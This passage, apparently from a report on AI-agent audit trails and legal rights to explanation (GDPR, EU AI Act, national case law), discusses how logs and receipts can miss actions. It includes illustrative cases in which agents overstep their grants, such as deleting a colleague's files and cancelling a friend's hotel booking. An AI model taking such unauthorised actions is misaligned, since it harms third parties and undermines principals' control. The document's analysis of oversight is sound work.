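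Receipts can't document an action that no outside service observed. If an agent deletes files on the computer where it runs, for example, there may be no other party to sign a receipt. A service could also collude with the operator to issue false receipts, although in practice a transaction often involves several services, which would all have to collude.

The log may also omit receipts. If it returns only 10 of Marta's 20 receipts, those 10 will still pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, Marta could download and search the whole log, or services could send their receipts to several independent logs. The current version of Sello includes none of these guarantees.

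The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The design also serves the principal better than anyone else. If Marta's agent used a stranger's name for a booking, the stranger couldn't decrypt the receipt and would have to ask Marta or the hotel.

### A log that the principal keeps

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and calls this the Right to History. The argument extends an idea in information ethics. If people have a right to see the data others hold about them, they should also have a right to see what software did on their behalf.

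Zhang's system, PunkGo, runs on the person's own computer. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, which checks them against each agent's limits and adds them to a log built as a Merkle tree. No provider holds the log, so none can withhold or edit it. In Zhang's tests, recording an action typically took no more than 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. When Zhang altered an entry directly in the database, its inclusion proof failed.

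The trusted program records actions but does not carry them out. The agent runs a command itself and then submits the result, so if it submits nothing, there is no entry. PunkGo does not verify that the submitted result is true. It also does not log actions that it rejects for exceeding an agent's limits, so an auditor can't see whether an agent kept trying to get around a rule. Zhang chose this deliberately and suggests logging rejections as an option.

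The person who controls the computer can stop the program, change the database and rebuild the whole tree. Marta may not mind this when she wants to know what her own agent did. But if she shows the log to a hotel that disputes her account, the hotel has no reason to trust it unless she published the root beforehand. The right as Zhang defines it would also not help Nadia, because the agent that deleted her files was acting for Alex.

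The three designs deal with different omissions:

| | Shaw | Figuera | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The operator's permission system | The service that the agent calls | A program on the principal's computer |
| What it guards against | Losing a decision in a crash | An agent or operator hiding a call | A provider withholding or editing the log |
| What can still be missing | Actions that bypass the check, and entries that the operator deletes | Actions that no participating service saw, and receipts that the log withholds | Actions that the agent doesn't submit or the program rejects |

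### Comparing several records

An omission is easier to find when several parties keep records of the same event. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and every service keep separate records, linked by an identifier passed along with the request. If the agent's record leaves out a booking, the hotel's should still contain it.

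The proposal has four types of record. Interaction records cover requests, replies and approvals. Action records cover what took effect at a tool or service. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom. Authorization transition records show every change in that authority, including narrowing, revocation and expiry, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. If Yue's agent had kept such records, they might have shown when each of her orders to stop arrived and whether the software treated any of them as a withdrawal of authority.

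Kuehlewind and Birkholz also separate two kinds of assurance, and a record can have either, both or neither. *Attestation* provides evidence about the computer and software that produced the record. Registration in a public log shows that the record existed at a certain time.

This is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and it is still far from being a standard. The first version dates from May 2026 and was due to expire on 19 November. According to Shaw, the IETF's work on agent auditing had reached only an exploratory session and had no working group yet.

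When records are missing, an auditor can sometimes recover some of the missing information from what the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, it identified the right agent in only 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The operator has to set up the method in advance, and it can't show whether an action followed the rules.

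### Current practice and cost

There is little direct evidence of how good most agents' audit trails are. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of which they classed as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They reason that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not cover the records.

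The count may also include many false alarms. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and marked 615 of them as probably false.

Their evidence on delay is more direct. A program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. CATP added about 85 milliseconds to each decision and took another 174 to verify a receipt. These figures come from different computers and cover different work, so they don't show which design is more efficient. But a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice either delay.

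The faster program reliably recorded which agent made a call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues themselves built this program, the scanner and the text-marking method. They have not yet tested all five properties together on one working system.

### Privacy and confidentiality

A complete audit trail is also a detailed file on everyone the agent dealt with. The log of Alex's run contains the names of Nadia's files, and the shop's log contains customers' emails and their disputes with their banks. A log may also reveal limits that a company wants to keep secret. Nian and colleagues argue that careful design can reduce this problem, but they do not work out how to reconcile detailed records with rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible.

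An audit trail can store a hash in place of the content, as Sello does for requests and responses. A plain hash hides very little when the content is easy to guess. Someone who knows that a refund was a whole number of dollars up to $1,000 can hash all 1,000 possibilities and look for the match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it and revealing that number only to people entitled to check the entry.

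Encryption lets the operator keep the content and still limit who reads it. Kodathala's system encrypts the sensitive parts of each entry. If someone has a right to have their data deleted, the system clears the encrypted content but keeps the entry and its hash, so the chain remains intact. An auditor can then see that an entry existed but not what it contained. Any rule that depends on the deleted facts becomes undecidable, as if nobody had recorded them. The operator could avoid this by keeping a narrower fact, such as "the owner was not the requester", and deleting the names. The auditor would then have to trust that the operator compared the names correctly.

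The log's structure determines how much an operator must disclose to prove one entry. To verify a CATP receipt, a checker needs that day's log up to the entry being checked. If the shop used this design, a customer checking her refund would also receive entries about the customers before her. An inclusion proof from a Merkle tree would give her only hashes of those entries.

Even when a public log is encrypted, anyone can see which service signed each Sello receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. An outsider could learn that one person's agent contacted a particular clinic nine times, though not what it asked for. Anyone who has the token can look up every receipt linked to it.

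Showing people only their own entries also makes omissions harder to find. Suppose the operator gives Nadia one entry about her files, with a valid inclusion proof. She can verify that this entry is in the log, but she can't tell from the proof whether the log contains a second one about other files of hers. Finding out requires searching the whole log, which Nadia shouldn't do because it contains other people's data. An independent auditor could search it under a duty of confidentiality and tell her how many entries concern her files. She could then check each entry herself, but she would have to trust the auditor's count.

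## What the law requires to be explained

Nadia can ask for logs, reruns and an auditor's count, but the law determines whether anyone has to provide them. Many countries require organisations to explain automated decisions. Legislators mostly wrote these requirements with credit scores, benefit formulas and job applications in mind, before AI agents were common.

Under data-protection law, an organisation's duty to explain a decision is mostly the same whether it uses a written policy or a model, though the explanation is much harder to give for a model. The choice matters more for public authorities, because France and Germany restrict what kind of system may take a decision on its own.

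### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

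Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article distinguishes between rules and models, so a points table and a neural network can trigger the same duty. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the wording entitled people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social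 and demographic data "equal weighting".

CK won that case in October 2019, and the ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. She went to court again. The explanation she had received also apparently described a different result from the one that lost her the contract. The agency had disclosed a score that showed very good credit, while the phone company had used an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

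The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give CK the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The Court also held that an organisation must explain its method even if the method is complicated.

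The Court suggested that, for credit profiles, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A program can derive this kind of answer for Carla from the refund policy. Either explanation can mislead if it leaves out a second reason for the refusal.

### What changes when a model decides

Suppose one phone company rejects anyone with three or more missed payments in the past year, and another has a language model read each applicant's file. The first company can tell a rejected customer that she missed four payments and would have got the contract with two. The second can list the data the model received, explain the model's instructions in plain terms, and rerun the model on her file with the number of missed payments changed to two. If the model accepts her in 18 of 20 reruns, that is useful for her to know, but it measures how the model tends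 to behave, whereas the first company's answer follows directly from its rule.

The judgment does not settle whether an answer of the second kind is enough. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, which a model's own rationale may not be. An explanation can be unfaithful even without a language model. In CK's case, the "equal weighting" explanation did not account for the assessment that the phone company had used.

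The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's law on artificial intelligence, says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. If that is right, the Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse limits which systems a company may use for significant decisions. A company that can't explain a model's decisions in the required way would have to choose a simpler system or give the decision to a person. The Court did not draw this conclusion, and a more lenient court might accept an account of the inputs, the instructions and a series of reruns.

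### When the explanation contains a secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

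This fits the idea that a claim is checkable if someone acting for the affected person can test it. CK would receive an explanation she can understand, and an authority bound by professional secrecy could compare it with the formula. The process is slow, though, as more than five years passed between CK's first victory and the Court's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna.

The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance, in the hope of never having to disclose the algorithm. That may serve customers well if the explanation is true, but they would have little way to check whether it is.

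### Pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have allowed automated decisions for a contract even where a human could have made them.

This part of the proposal has met resistance. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states left out the proposed weakening of Article 22. The European Parliament's draft report of June 2026 also largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments'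 negotiating position on 21 October, and the final text depends on talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### The AI Act's duties

Whether the EU's 2024 AI Act applies depends more on the type of system. The Act covers AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer outputs from inputs. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore cover a model that made the shop's refund decisions, but not an ordinary program that made the same decisions by applying the shop's refund policy.

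Systems with handwritten rules may fall on the same side of the boundary as models. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in July 2026 to amend the Act, includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation in a list of technologies. The nurse scheduler that Merhout and Inclezan built could count as one of these, even though people wrote all its policies.

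The duties that matter most here apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the areas where these are used, including recruitment, education, credit and public benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it professionally its deployer:

| | Who owes it | To whom | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | No named individual | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
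| Article 26(6) | Deployer | No named individual | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer | The person concerned | Tell them that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

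Logs under Article 12 must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The general wording does not mention grants, approvals or the identity of a principal, so a log could meet this requirement even if an auditor of the kind Nian and colleagues describe could not tell from it whether an action was within scope. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended, the database used, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

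Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated. A job applicant could therefore use Article 86 when a recruiter made the final choice after reading a model's ranking, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover.

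Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's explanation is available. BEUC also argues that courts should read "meaningful" in the AI Act as the Court of Justice read it in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Courts will probably do so, since the two provisions use the word for similar purposes, but that judgment interpreted only the GDPR.

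### What the 2026 regulation postponed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 26.

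Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation neither amended nor postponed it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's consolidated text, also shows no change. Formally, people have therefore had this right since August 2026.

People affected by an AI system's decision may have little use for the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 concerns "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators listed exactly what they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out. The deployer's argument seems stronger, because the right depends on a category that has no legal effect yet.

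A transitional rule could narrow the right even after that date. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was already on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts operators of systems without such changes from Article 86 too. If a recruitment model is launched in November 2027 and left largely unchanged, rejected applicants might never have a right to an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

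The regulation also strengthened a duty to explain AI systems to a regulator. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group, probably including several coding agents. The Office can order operators to explain their systems and to keep any data and documents it needs, but only to check compliance with the Act. A person like Nadia could therefore complain to the Office but could not make it investigate a deletion that broke no rule in the Act.

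### When a public authority decides

A public authority that refuses a benefit is using power the law gave it, so it generally has to show that it used that power properly, whereas a shop can choose its own refund policy. Courts and legislatures have therefore gone further in distinguishing between rules and models for public authorities than for businesses.

France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, set the clearest limits in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. The law under review allowed authorities to take some individual decisions entirely by algorithm, and the Council accepted this on several conditions. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The affected person must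 be able to appeal, and the algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or religion.

The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain intelligibly and in detail how it was applied to the person. It concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

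Developers fix most language models' weights before release, and the models do not change while in use, so the ban on self-revising algorithms may not cover them. The requirement behind the ban still applies, however, and an authority would struggle to explain in detail how billions of fixed numbers led to one refusal. An agent with a memory is closer to the banned kind. When Yue's agent reported that it had saved her rule, it was describing a change to the instructions it would follow next time. If a benefits agent made such changes without an official's approval, the Council's ban would plausibly apply.

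French administrative law also lets the person ask how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from, what parameters and weights it applied to their case, and what operations it carried out. An authority using a written formula can supply all of this. The requirement to disclose parameters and weights has no obvious meaning for a language model, since no single weight corresponds to a person's income or family size.

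Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or evaluative judgement. For example, software can award a fixed sum to which a family with two children is entitled, but a person must take part if the decision depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

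The section does not mention models, but it leaves little use for them. Where the law fixes the answer, an ordinary program can normally calculate it and explain it exactly. A model would be most useful for matters of judgement, which the section reserves for people. A model could still help establish the facts, for example by reading a scanned certificate, and an error there could change the decision even though the legal rule left no discretion. German law can also require less explanation for automated decisions, since section 39 of the same Act lets an authority omit the reasons if the circumstances do not call for them.

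Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached its position in disputes about school teachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign thousands of them to posts. Some ended up far from home even though lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted, and nobody could tell them why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in its own right. The rule had to be knowable, so the teachers had to be able to find out who had made it, how it reached decisions, what priorities it applied and what data it treated as relevant. A judge also had to be able to review it fully. The court thought that such a rule should provide a definite answer for every possible case, because a computer has no discretion.

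In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court relaxed that last point and saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. It kept the requirement of knowability and added that an algorithm may not discriminate or be the only basis for a decision. It also rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that provides software for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This position on confidentiality is stricter than the case-by-case balancing in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

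The teachers' algorithm was a set of instructions that somebody had written, so a court could demand to see them. Disclosing a language model's weights would technically reveal how it works, but wouldn't help a teacher or a judge understand it.

### Benefit formulas in American courts

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat many existing benefits and public jobs as property. Due process normally includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to dispute them.

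Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When the formula cut many of the budgets, the state sent notices without explaining why and at first refused to disclose the method. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court upheld an order in 2015 that stopped the cuts because the notices were inadequate. A year later, the trial court held that the formula itself was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The recipients could make that argument only because they had by then seen how the formula worked.

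Houston's school district used scores from a private company's statistical model to decide which teachers to dismiss. The company kept its software secret, the district did not verify the scores, and the teachers could not recalculate them. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to detect mistakes in their own scores. The court noted that the company could keep its trade secrets, but if secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop the district from dismissing teachers based on the secret scores. The parties settled before a final judgment.

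Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received, using their own judgement. The state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, and many lost hours. State courts blocked the change in *Ledgerwood* because the agency had not given the public proper notice. The agency had a duty to explain the rule before anyone applied it. An agency can publish a written rule and invite comments on each threshold, but with a model the public has no thresholds to comment on.

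None of these cases involved a language model, and two involved formulas that an expert could read. Explanations failed because agencies kept the formulas secret or had never tested them. Using a written policy instead of a model therefore makes an explanation possible, but an affected person gets one only if the authority has to disclose the policy.

### Credit, California and the United Kingdom

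US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just reply that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. Regulation B has no exception for complex models. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a model to decide applications if the model is too opaque to yield specific reasons.

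This old duty has adapted well to new methods, but it requires less than the European one. According to the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Arunkumar V's results suggest otherwise for denials under written rules, where leaving out one reason can make the rest useless.

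California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. A person will then be able to ask what the business used the technology for, how it processed their information to produce its output, and what the outcome was. As under the GDPR, the duty applies whether the technology is a rule or a model. Businesses may withhold trade secrets and do not have to show them to an authority, as they would in Europe.

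The United Kingdom has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions but kept a duty to explain them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data. They must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

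California and the UK both try to define when human involvement exempts a decision from the rules. In the UK, the involvement must be "meaningful". In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Alex's one-second click on a command he could not have checked would fail California's test. In the EU, the Court of Justice closed a similar gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. As Arthur Cox summarises it, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

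Without these tests, an organisation could escape its duty by adding a person who approves everything. The affected person would then have fewer rights when a careless approver was involved than when software decided alone.

### How well the duties fit agents

Many of an agent's actions are not significant enough to meet the threshold. The Court of Justice treated the case over CK's €10 contract as one about an automated decision, so small sums are not automatically excluded, though nobody had asked it to rule on that point. Carla might argue that refusing her $140 refund significantly affects her, and a shop would probably dispute that. A wrong calendar entry or an unwanted email is very unlikely to qualify.

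Other actions affect a person without being decisions about them. Alex's agent deleted files, and Nadia suffered the consequences, but the agent did not assess her. Annex III of the AI Act does not cover ordinary file management, so Article 86 wouldn't help her either.

Nadia might get further with the general right to see her own data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked at his records. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why the bank had consulted his data. He could learn the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then their privacy had to be weighed. If Nadia's files contained personal data about her, she could use this ruling to ask her employer when and why the agent accessed them. An agent has no privacy to protect, but Alex does, and she needs his name to find out who granted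 the authority.

The law leaves another gap when agents work for private individuals. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If Marta's agent sends a rude message to a stranger, she generally owes the stranger no explanation under either law. The company that supplies the agent may have its own duties, depending on how it handles the data.

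The duties also concern a different subject. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. Suppose a landlord's agent rejects a tenant. The explanation that CK won would tell the tenant which data led to the rejection. It would not tell them whether the landlord had authorised the agent to reject anyone, or only to collect applications. For the five claims of an account of authority, EU law currently offers this:

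| Claim | Closest duty | What the affected person still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entitled to do so made a grant | GDPR Article 28, under which a company processing data for another needs documented instructions | Any right to see the instructions |
| The grant was in force | None specifically | The start, end and any withdrawal |
| A named rule, model or person permitted the action | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) and AI Act Article 86 | The permission decision, where it is separate from the outcome |
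| The action was within scope | None specifically | The limits of the grant |
| Nobody altered the record | AI Act Articles 12 and 26, from December 2027 | Any requirement that an outsider can verify the logs |

Article 28 comes closest to requiring a record of a grant of authority. If a hospital uses another company's agent to handle patients' data, the company may normally act only on the hospital's documented instructions, and must be able to show the hospital that it did. These duties protect the hospital rather than the patient, and they don't apply when an organisation runs its own agent.

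### Whether to extend them

The reason for the existing duties to explain also supports a wider one. BEUC argues that people need explanations to use their other rights, such as the right to complain. CK could not contest a credit score without knowing how the agency reached it. Someone harmed by an agent is in a worse position, because they may not know whether to complain to the principal, the operator or the company that made the model. This argument applies whether or not the action was a "decision", so the present threshold looks arbitrary when an agent can delete a year of someone's work without deciding anything about that person.

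A duty to explain an agent's authority might also be easier to meet than the existing duty to explain an outcome, because it would not require anyone to work out what happened inside a model, and a careful operator already keeps the necessary records.

BEUC wants deployers of high-risk systems to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. That is reasonable for a refused mortgage but would be unmanageable for an agent's ordinary tool calls. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, and a notice about each would be as useless as a hundred permission prompts. A duty to answer on request avoids most of this problem, provided the operator must keep the records until a request arrives.

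The burden of regulation is a stronger objection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only provided more time. If regulators could not prepare the standards for hiring and credit systems by the original deadline, standards for a new duty covering every agent would probably be late too. The duty would also be hardest on small firms, which are less likely to have the necessary records.

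A wider duty could also harm the principal's privacy. To explain why an agent cancelled a hotel booking, an operator might have to reveal that Marta was ill. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet* would partly solve this, because an authority could see the full grant and confirm to the hotel that it covered cancellations. But no authority could do this for every disputed booking, so most people would have to rely on a redacted record or an independent auditor.

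Another objection to a new duty is that if the law simply required "reasons" for an agent's actions, the easiest way to comply would be to have a model write some, whether or not they reflected why the agent acted. Any extension of the law should therefore require records of the authority granted to the agent, its limits and the permission decision. A free-text rationale could accompany these records but not replace them.

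Opponents can also point out that a court can often order disclosure of relevant documents once a dispute is under way, and that rules on who must prove authority may already put pressure on an operator with no records. But a person usually needs some information before deciding whether a lawsuit is worth the expense, and a court can't order anyone to produce a log that nobody kept.

These objections are stronger against a general duty to explain everything an agent does than against a narrow one. A reasonable narrow duty would apply to organisations but not households, begin with a request from someone who can show that an action harmed them, and let an authority inspect anything confidential. It would also require a deployer that refuses an explanation to give reasons within a short deadline, as BEUC proposes. Nadia could then learn on whose authority the agent acted and what permitted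 the deletion, or at least why her employer would not tell her.

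## A disputed action, worked through

Nadia had to argue from a log that named no owners and a click that took one second. The invented case below shows what an account of authority can settle when the records are complete.

Ana and her friend Ben (not the shop's customer) have planned a weekend in Lisbon. Ana bought the flights. Ben paid €240 for a hotel room and added the booking to a shared trip on a travel site so Ana could see the address. The site lets anyone in a shared trip cancel any booking in it, but it didn't tell Ben that.

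On Tuesday Ana learns that she has to work that weekend. She tells her AI assistant, "Rebook our Lisbon trip for the weekend after. Spend up to €600." The assistant moves the flights for €310, books a different hotel for €220 and cancels Ben's room. Ben's hotel keeps €120 as a fee and refunds €120 to his card.

Ben finds out from an automatic email. Ana is surprised too, because she expected the assistant to ask Ben's hotel to move the dates. Both ask the company that runs the assistant why its system allowed the cancellation.

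### The records

The company has four records:

```
grant      ana to assistant, Lisbon trip, up to 600 EUR
           Tuesday 18:02 to 22:00
approval   "Move 2 flights, replace hotel. Total 530 EUR."
           shown 18:09:05, answered 18:09:11, allow
decision   cancel booking 7731: allow, 18:10:02
receipt    signed by the travel site
           booking 7731 cancelled 18:10:04
           fee 120 EUR, refund 120 EUR to card ending 4471
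```

The receipt is the least realistic of these, since Figuera put 2026 adoption of such receipts at zero. The approval is more typical. Neither the fee nor Ben appears in it, and Ana answered it in six seconds.

### If a written rule allowed it

A program can't apply a rule to "rebook our Lisbon trip", so suppose the company's app first turned Ana's request into a form. The form lists three actions (book, change, cancel), names the trip and limits the charges to her card to €600. Ana signed it, and the program then applied this policy:

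```
travel-policy, version 3

trip-booking   ALLOW  if the grant lists the action
                      and the booking is in the trip
                      and charges to principal's card <= limit
```

The form lists cancellations, booking 7731 is in the Lisbon trip, and 530 ≤ 600, so the outcome is "allow". Anyone who reruns version 3 can see the problem, which is that the rule doesn't depend on who holds the booking. The company could fix this by adding one line that denies any cancellation of a booking in someone else's name.

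### If a permission checker allowed it

Now suppose the app has no form, and the grant contains only Ana's own sentence, the trip and the times. A model receives her sentence, the approved plan and the command to cancel booking 7731, and returns "allow" without a reason.

The stored input doesn't mention Ben, so the model can't have taken his interest in the room into account. The company reruns the decision 20 times, and the model allows the cancellation in 17 of the runs. The company then adds the sentence "Ben paid for this room" to the input, and the model allows the cancellation in only three of another 20 runs. The missing fact very probably mattered, although the three approvals mean that including it would not have protected Ben every time.

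Ana's limit is also harder to apply without the form. "Spend up to €600" could mean the charges to her card, which came to €530, or the whole cost of changing the trip, which came to €650 including Ben's €120 fee. The form settled this in advance by defining the limit, though not necessarily as Ana would have chosen.

### The two accounts side by side

| Claim | Evidence | Test | Result with the written rule | Result with the permission checker |
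|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the right to do so made a grant | Ana's grant, and the hotel's booking in Ben's name | Ask who had the right to cancel the room | Fails: Ben did, and he gave no grant | Fails for the same reason |
| The grant was in force | Times of the grant, any withdrawal and the receipt | Check that 18:10 falls between 18:02 and 22:00, with no withdrawal | Holds | Holds |
| A named rule, model or person permitted the action | Decision record | Run the decision again | Holds: version 3 always allows it | Holds: the record names the model, which agreed in 17 of 20 reruns |
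| The action lay within the scope of the grant | Ana's form or sentence, and the plan she approved | Compare the cancellation with them | Holds: the form lists cancellations, and €530 is under the limit | Undetermined: "replace hotel" and "up to €600" each have two readings |
| Nobody altered the record | Hash chain, a fingerprint published that night, and the travel site's receipt | Recompute the fingerprints and compare the receipt | Holds | Holds |

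The cancellation was permitted but unauthorised in both versions, because an account fails if any of its claims fails. Ana's approval can't fix that, just as Alex's click couldn't authorise deleting Nadia's files.

The company's best reply is that Ben did give a kind of permission when he added his booking to a shared trip. This argument would be strong, and the first claim might hold, if the site had told him that other members could cancel the booking. But he shared it to show Ana an address, and the site didn't mention cancellations. It gave Ana the technical ability to cancel his room without his permission.

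The written rule gives a better explanation because the company can point to the exact omission and prove that it made the difference. But the rule would not necessarily have led to a better decision. If Ben's name had been in the input, the model would probably have stopped the cancellation, while version 3 would have allowed it even then.

### What each person receives

Few people would want to read the table. With the written rule, the company could send Ana this notice:

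> At 18:10 on Tuesday, your assistant cancelled a hotel room that Ben had paid for, and the hotel kept €120 of his money. Our system allowed this because you had signed a form that let the assistant cancel bookings in your Lisbon trip, but the system did not check whose booking it was. You could not give permission for Ben's room, so our system should have stopped the cancellation. You can open the form, the plan you approved and the travel site's receipt below. You can also withdraw the assistant's access now. If you disagree with this explanation, you can reply to reach a member of staff or ask the independent reviewer to check our records.

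And Ben could receive this one:

> An AI assistant cancelled your hotel room at 18:10 on Tuesday. It was acting for Ana, who shares the Lisbon trip with you. You had not given it permission, and Ana could not give permission for you. Our system allowed the cancellation because it did not check whose booking it was. The hotel kept €120 of your money. You can claim it from us by replying with case number 7731-B. You don't need an account with us. If you disagree with this explanation, the independent reviewer can examine our records for you for free.

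If a model made the decision, the middle paragraph of Ana's notice would have to change:

> An AI model checked the cancellation and allowed it without giving a reason. We had not told it that the room was Ben's. When we repeated the check 20 times, the model allowed the cancellation 17 times. When we added that Ben had paid, it allowed the cancellation 3 times out of 20. We can't tell from your request whether you wanted the assistant to cancel a hotel booking.

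This is honest, but it gives Ana less that she can check. Neither notice includes a reason written by the assistant, because such a reason would not be evidence of its authority.

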